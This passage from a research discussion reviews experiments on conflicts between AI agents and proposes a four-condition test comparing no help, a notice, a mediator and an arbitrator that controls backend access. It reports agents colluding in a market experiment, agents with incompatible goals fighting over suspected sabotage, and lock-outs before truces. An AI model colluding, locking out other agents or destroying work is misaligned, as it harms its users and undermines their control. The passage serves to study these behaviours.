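None of these experiments tested agents in the same defensive conflict with and without an arbiter. Dai and colleagues compared the periods before and after a ruler emerged, but by the later one the agents also had more experience of one another. Long gave both groups of agents the vote. The market experiment compared regimes properly, but its agents were colluding rather than defending themselves. Anthropic's agents with incompatible goals fought over what they took for sabotage, but they had no arbiter.

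Researchers could repeat that experiment with four groups of agents. The first would get no help, the second only a notice of the others' orders, the third a mediator that recommended a solution, and the fourth an arbitrator that controlled access to the backend. If the notice ended the fights as quickly as the arbitrator did, the agents had mainly lacked information. If only the arbitrator ended them, the agents had needed someone to enforce a decision.

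The test would need agents that still fight. Mythos 5 made peace so reliably that even a perfect arbiter could hardly raise its truce rate, although the arbiter might prevent some of the lock-outs that came before the truces. An arbiter's effect would be easier to detect with older models or mixed groups. Researchers should also measure how much work the agents destroyed and whether their users accepted the outcome. Some runs should include a real intruder, because an arbiter that stops agents from fighting one another might also make them slower to stop an attack.
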